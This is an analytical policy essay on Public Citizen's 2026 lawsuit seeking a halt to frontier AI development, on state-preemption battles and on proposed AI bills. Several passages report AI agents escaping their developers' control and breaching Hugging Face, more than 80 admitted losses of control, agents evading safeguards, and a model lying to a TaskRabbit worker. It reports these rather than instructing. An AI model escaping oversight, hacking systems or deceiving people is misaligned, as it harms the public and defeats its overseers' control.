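2. Developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the complaint defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

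The fourth is the easiest to tie to existing law, since hacking is already illegal. No statute expressly forbids a company from building AGI, so the first two need another legal basis. The groups rely on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite both past incidents and possible future harm. The past incidents fit the doctrine better, because a hacked computer is property that someone could not use safely, while the worst harms the groups fear have not happened.

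The plaintiffs must also show that they were entitled to sue. Since 2004 the statute has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models. That claim has a decent chance because of a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling in a case against the insurer Aetna. The court held that an organisation meets the requirement if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the spending is not part of the lawsuit. Public Citizen was already campaigning on AI and plainly spent staff time on the July breach. It may have more trouble linking its costs to all five companies, because that breach involved only OpenAI.

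According to Hetzscholdt, the order the groups want would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones on 12 November 2026, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. This goes further than the 2023 pause, which Claypool and Hunt aimed mainly at product releases. The order would still let the companies keep running today's systems, even though the plaintiffs say these are "already autonomously breaking the law". A judge would also have to decide whether a model counts as "more capable" if it improves at programming but gets worse at something else.

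Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want to bar it from building self-improving AI unless it can align the models with human values, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI could continue under either demand if it met the conditions. After Florida's request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. He also said that policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits partly meet that objection by naming five companies.

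As of 13 November no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of agents evading safeguards credible but calls the existential claims speculative, and he doubts that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. He also objects that the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. He argues that nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave, but society permits them because people can test and monitor them and limit the risks. The plaintiffs could reply that AI companies have failed to do this, and they could cite the July breach as a good example.

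The question of who should decide is harder for the plaintiffs. California judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and in this one a single trial judge would set the pace of an industry. The complaint argues that "no other industry" may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. But it was mostly legislatures that put drug makers and airlines under safety regulators, so the comparison supports a new law better than it supports an injunction.

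### Are the executives' warnings good evidence?

Much of the case for catastrophe consists of quotations from people Public Citizen tells the public not to trust. This need not be inconsistent. One can distrust a company's reassurances and still believe its admissions, because people seldom lie against their own interests. But that reasoning holds only if the statement went against the speaker's interests at the time and the speaker was in a position to know whether it was true.

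Several of the quotations fail the first condition. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" along the way. He was not yet running OpenAI and had little to lose by saying so. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, the year before he helped to found OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was running a leading AI company when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. But that is a personal estimate of the future, and inside knowledge can inform it but not settle it. The warning may also have helped his company, since such warnings can make a product seem powerful and its maker seem conscientious. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had already complained of this kind of "AI hype" in 2023.

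The plaintiffs note that two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic warned in its registration statement for selling shares to the public that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning looks riskier for Anthropic to make, since no company wants to frighten investors. But securities law punishes firms for leaving risks out, so their lawyers tend to include everything. The warning also concerns how large a loss could be, not how likely it is.

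OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is much better evidence. The company was well placed to know about these specific past events, and it made the admission to an official who was investigating it. Coxon's warning also carries some weight because he gave up his job and had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both the admission and the warning support the claim that companies cannot reliably control the agents they have now, but neither does much to show that a future system would kill everyone. For that, the plaintiffs need the "science and independent experts" they also invoke.

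The executives' quotations can also be used in court to show what the companies believed. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. A company whose leader sees a one-in-four chance of disaster and carries on has a lot to explain, even if the estimate is wrong. Branch's charge of hypocrisy also relies on the companies' own statements. He argued that if the threat justifies urgent help from the government, it justifies binding rules. This is a fair reply to the companies, but it doesn't establish how serious the threat is, which a judge asked to freeze an industry would have to know.

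### California blames the company

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom Weissman had pressed over OpenAI's restructuring, gives a different account of the July attack. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and partly blames OpenAI's "self-serving statements" for them. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company also ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took a similar view, saying OpenAI's reply to his questions revealed "significant security errors".

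This is closer to what Public Citizen wrote in 2023, when Claypool and Hunt insisted that there is human agency behind everything an AI tool does. In July 2026 the group used the word "rogue", which risks making the company sound like a bystander.

California also sues under the Unfair Competition Law, but it adds a claim under a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act directly against a nuisance, and it seeks civil penalties. Its theory supports a narrower remedy, because if bad containment caused the breach, a court can order better containment and let the research continue. The nonprofits need the stronger claim that neither OpenAI nor anyone else has a reliable method of control.

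The two accounts overlap more than Bonta's scorn for science fiction suggests. He too says that the models behave unpredictably and can be deceptive and destructive in pursuing a task, and he quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Incidents at Anthropic also make it harder to blame everything on one careless company. But on the evidence from July alone, California's case is easier to make, because the known security failures explain much of the breach and nobody has shown that a well-guarded test would have failed too.

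### A lawsuit against slowing down

Four of the five companies also face a lawsuit that accuses them of being too cautious. AI users in Florida and California say Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September.

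The case shows a tension in Public Citizen's position. The group counts market concentration among the harms of AI, and antitrust law exists to prevent things like dominant firms agreeing to hold back their products. But the group also blames competition for making companies reckless, and such an agreement would ease the competitive pressure. A court order would avoid the antitrust problem because a judge, rather than a group of rivals, would set the limit.

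The order would still affect competition because it would bind only the five defendants, so other developers, including those in China, could catch up and pass them. That might reduce concentration while leaving the danger in place. If the judge measured each defendant against its own best system, the order would also preserve the current ranking among the five. The federal licensing system that Public Citizen proposed in 2023 would also cover newcomers, though the largest companies could most easily afford to comply.

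## Whom does it work with, and on which bills?

In May 2024 Public Citizen and four other groups wrote to Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds, who were preparing AI legislation. The other signers were the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank; the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation; Public Knowledge, which campaigns on internet policy; and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. None of them was an AI-safety group. In Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, Lisa Gilbert called unchecked AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy". She plainly didn't mean a threat to human survival, which is how AI-safety groups use "existential".

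Two years later Public Citizen was writing to Congress with the Future of Life Institute. The two camps still disagreed about which dangers matter most, but both opposed preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium threatened deepfake laws that consumer groups had won in the states, as well as frontier AI bills that AI-safety groups were pushing in California and New York. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) names Public Citizen as a coordinator of a petition against the moratorium, alongside Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. Encode, an AI-safety group founded by students, supported the petition. Demand Progress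 (2025) organised a separate letter whose signatories, including a climate group and an association of school superintendents, admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the bill.

At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers. This gave Public Citizen much of what it campaigns for, but Branch rejected it as a "Trojan horse" in the group's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). He pointed to a clause that barred states from enforcing any law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, and said it would undermine every state consumer protection law. He was assuming that courts would read those words in the industry's favour, but nobody could have known in advance which laws would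 survive. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Republicans next tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and gave up in early December. Meanwhile, a draft executive order had leaked, directing the Justice Department to sue states whose AI laws "burden interstate commerce". Branch told the House committee on 10 December that such an order would be illegal. President Trump signed one the next day. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but it can force the state to defend that law in court.

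In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The requirements for developers made the bill harder to oppose than the previous attempt, but Public Citizen and more than 130 other groups asked congressional leaders to reject it.

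In Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), policy adviser Colin McGlynn warned about pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children. But most state laws on deepfakes govern how people use AI, so a ban on laws "targeting the development" of models might not affect them. The laws most clearly at risk were the frontier AI laws that AI-safety groups had just won in California and New York, so Public Citizen may have been defending its allies' laws more than its own.

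### Who should decide?

Branch's argument for state laws is mainly about democracy. He told the House committee that communities had debated these laws, passed them with votes from both parties and begun to enforce them, while Congress had done almost nothing. He wants federal law to be "a floor of protection, not a ceiling", so that every American has some protection and any state can add more.

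This argument works best against the executive order, which bypassed Congress, and the defence bill, where the language would have passed without a hearing. It works less well against the Obernolte-Trahan bill, because Congress is elected too, and an open vote for one national rule would also be a democratic decision. The argument is also harder to make for state rules on frontier AI, because a model developed in California is sold in all fifty states, so Californian legislators are in effect deciding for people who cannot vote for them.

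The industry's main objection to state AI laws is the practical problem of rules that differ from state to state. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, the technology trade association NetChoice warned of a "harmful, growing patchwork" of state rules. Some supporters of state laws share this worry. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised California's frontier AI law but said federal standards were still essential to avoid a patchwork, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

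Public Citizen has given two answers to the objection that state rules stifle innovation, and one is much better than the other. The weaker answer is in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), where Branch dismissed the objection as an "industry talking point" and cited investors' valuations of AI companies, including more than $500 billion for OpenAI and $183 billion for Anthropic. But California had not yet enacted its frontier AI law, so those valuations could hardly show that companies thrive under such laws. Three months later, Branch himself told the House committee that AI valuations were far above anything the companies' revenue could justify.

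The better answer to the objection is in the June 2026 letter, whose signatories wrote that states had passed few such laws and had deliberately made them compatible. Some differences remain. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can satisfy both laws by meeting the shorter deadline, so the difference is a burden but creates little conflict. The objection would be stronger if many more states passed laws that were harder to reconcile.

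### The open letter of 31 July 2026

Ten days after the breach at Hugging Face became public, Public Citizen published its broadest joint appeal, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). More than 40 organisations and ten individuals, mostly academics, signed it. They wanted Congress to investigate immediately and to consider whether developing and testing frontier AI requires stronger laws and independent oversight. They also wanted states to keep the power to adopt stricter rules.

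The signatories blamed OpenAI for the breach, writing that it "arose from decisions OpenAI made", since the company had determined what the system could do, designed the test, set its objectives and controlled the safeguards. Public Citizen had called the system "rogue" in its own July statement. The signatories never used that word, but they described the system as escaping, planning an intrusion and acting autonomously. They therefore accepted that it had got out of control and still held the company responsible, two ideas that Claypool and Hunt had not managed to combine in 2023.

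Four of the signatories are AI-safety groups: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, The Alliance for Secure AI and ARI. Common Cause and the Black Voters Matter Fund work on democracy and voting rights, while Public Knowledge and Consumer Action represent consumers. The groups' concerns overlap somewhat. ARI had campaigned against the moratorium partly on behalf of children and artists, and Encode supports lawsuits over harmful chatbots. About a third of the organisations were environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth and Stand.earth, and they far outnumbered the AI-safety groups. Public Citizen's campaign on data centres may explain why so many environmental groups joined.

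The wording was broad enough for all the groups, from civil rights to AI safety, to sign without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone or whether the danger is mainly about corporate power. The signatories wrote that AI can "enable bad actors" and that flaws in models cause "harmful outcomes for citizens", phrases that could cover a bioweapon or a biased hiring tool. They warned of "irreversible harm" without mentioning extinction, and asked for "risk-based guardrails" without saying which risks should come first. They did not ask for a pause, licences or a ban on superintelligence.

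The many signatories made a modest request. An investigation might have established what went wrong at OpenAI, but the signatories had not agreed on what Congress should do with the findings. They also made at least one careless mistake. Their second example, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude, refers to the "GTIG cyber campaign", but GTIG is Google's threat-research team.

### Six bills without a recorded position

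Public Citizen has been clear about which federal bills it opposes, but it is much harder to find out which frontier AI laws it supports. The table includes the SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill by Cruz that Branch attacked in his testimony.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Public Citizen's position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium (2025) | Stop states from enforcing AI laws | Opposed |
| SANDBOX Act (2025) | Let AI companies obtain waivers from federal rules | Opposed |
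| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (2026) | Add duties on catastrophic risk; bar state laws on model development for three years | Opposed |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Require safeguards against AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | None found |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Set safety and transparency rules for frontier developers | None found |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Require the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks | None found |
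| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Require federal testing before deployment | None found |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Let people sue over AI systems as defective products | None found |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | None found |

Several of Public Citizen's allies did take sides on AI bills, though this doesn't establish what Public Citizen itself thought of the bills. Encode helped lead the campaign for SB 53, according to Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which later signed the July letter, campaigned for the RAISE Act. ARI welcomed Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for tests of loss of control and use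 as weapons, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

The AI LEAD Act is the most surprising case, because Public Citizen is not among the twelve endorsers listed in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, even though the bill closely matches its own view. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed to treat AI systems as products, so that an injured user could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. Branch likewise told the House committee that companies "must bear responsibility" for the injuries their AI products cause. Sponsors draw up endorser lists early, so they may simply not have asked Public Citizen by then.

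The same caution applies to all six bills, and an organisation with limited staff may leave some to its allies. Still, Public Citizen went to court in November 2026 to stop frontier AI development without having publicly backed any of the main bills to regulate it. That makes it hard to tell what rules would satisfy the group.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to what Public Citizen asked for in court. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

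Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People usually reserve the word for AI that far exceeds human ability, but under this definition a system would only have to equal it. A regulator would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is, and today's models already equal skilled people at many tasks.

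The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ability to deceive is a low bar, since GPT-4 had already met it by 2023, when it lied to the TaskRabbit worker. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

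The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He also said that China would keep developing it anyway, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

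Castro is right that a ban would give up real benefits, and nobody has shown that AI is about to disempower humanity. But he was writing after the July breach, when loss of control was no longer speculative. His point about China is the hardest to answer. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin without waiting for one. If developers can control the systems they are racing to build, the United States might reasonably want to build them first, but a lead in AI that nobody can control is worth little.

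The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later the Alliance joined Public Citizen's lawsuit. The suit is narrower than the ban because it covers only five companies and carries no threat of prison, but it is arguably still not a measured approach.

### A bargain that could divide the allies

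The alliance would face its hardest test if Congress offered strong rules for frontier AI in return for overriding state consumer laws. Anthropic has come close to proposing such a trade. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks". That month Public Citizen and the other opponents of the Obernolte-Trahan bill told Congress to leave state laws alone until it offered much stronger protection "on each area it would erase", in a passage reproduced in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). A good federal law on bioweapons might justify overriding a state's chatbot law under Anthropic's condition, but the coalition's condition would require a better federal chatbot law.

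In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Private evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would check for such risks. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

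Most of the harms Public Citizen has documented would fall outside those limits. A chatbot that encourages suicide is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack, and an election deepfake usually causes no physical injury. Consumer groups would gain almost nothing from the draft and could lose state laws.

AI-safety advocates also attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The safety advocates objected mainly because the draft's safety rules were weak, so they might respond differently to a bill with strong ones. A group that sees a serious chance of human extinction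 within a few years could reasonably give up some state chatbot laws for a federal law that reduced that risk.

Public Citizen does not seem to have commented on Anthropic's draft, but it had already ruled out this kind of trade in September 2025, when Branch urged senators to reject any federal proposal that would preempt stronger state laws. The AI-safety groups that signed the July letter also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, but no one had yet offered them a strong federal law in exchange.

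### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some of Public Citizen's older allies would object to the partnership itself. In their 2023 statement, the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued that it is dangerous to distract ourselves with an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse. In their view, such talk draws attention away from exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies, and it makes the machine seem responsible for its makers' choices.

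There is some evidence against the first part of this argument. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe, but it did not make them worry less about present harms. That is reassuring about public opinion, but lawmakers and campaigners have limited time, so work on one risk could still displace work on another. Public Citizen itself kept working on AI companions and election deepfakes in 2026.

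The July letter gives Bender's side more support. Civil-rights and consumer groups signed it, but its specific requests all concern frontier AI, and none deals with discrimination, deepfakes or chatbots. The signatories did, however, blame the company, as Bender and her co-authors had asked.

Public Citizen and Fight for the Future are both outside the AI-safety camp, and both have come to take the larger danger more seriously. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for its campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare, responded in September 2026 to AI executives' calls for a pause. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". Like Branch, Greer distrusts the executives but believes them when they say the technology is dangerous.

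Greer did not call for a halt to development, however. She wanted strict regulation that would not undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, or entrench the largest companies. Public Knowledge, Common Cause and Consumer Action had signed the July letter, but none joined the lawsuit. Like others, Public Citizen accepted that AI could be catastrophic, but it went further than these groups by suing for a halt.
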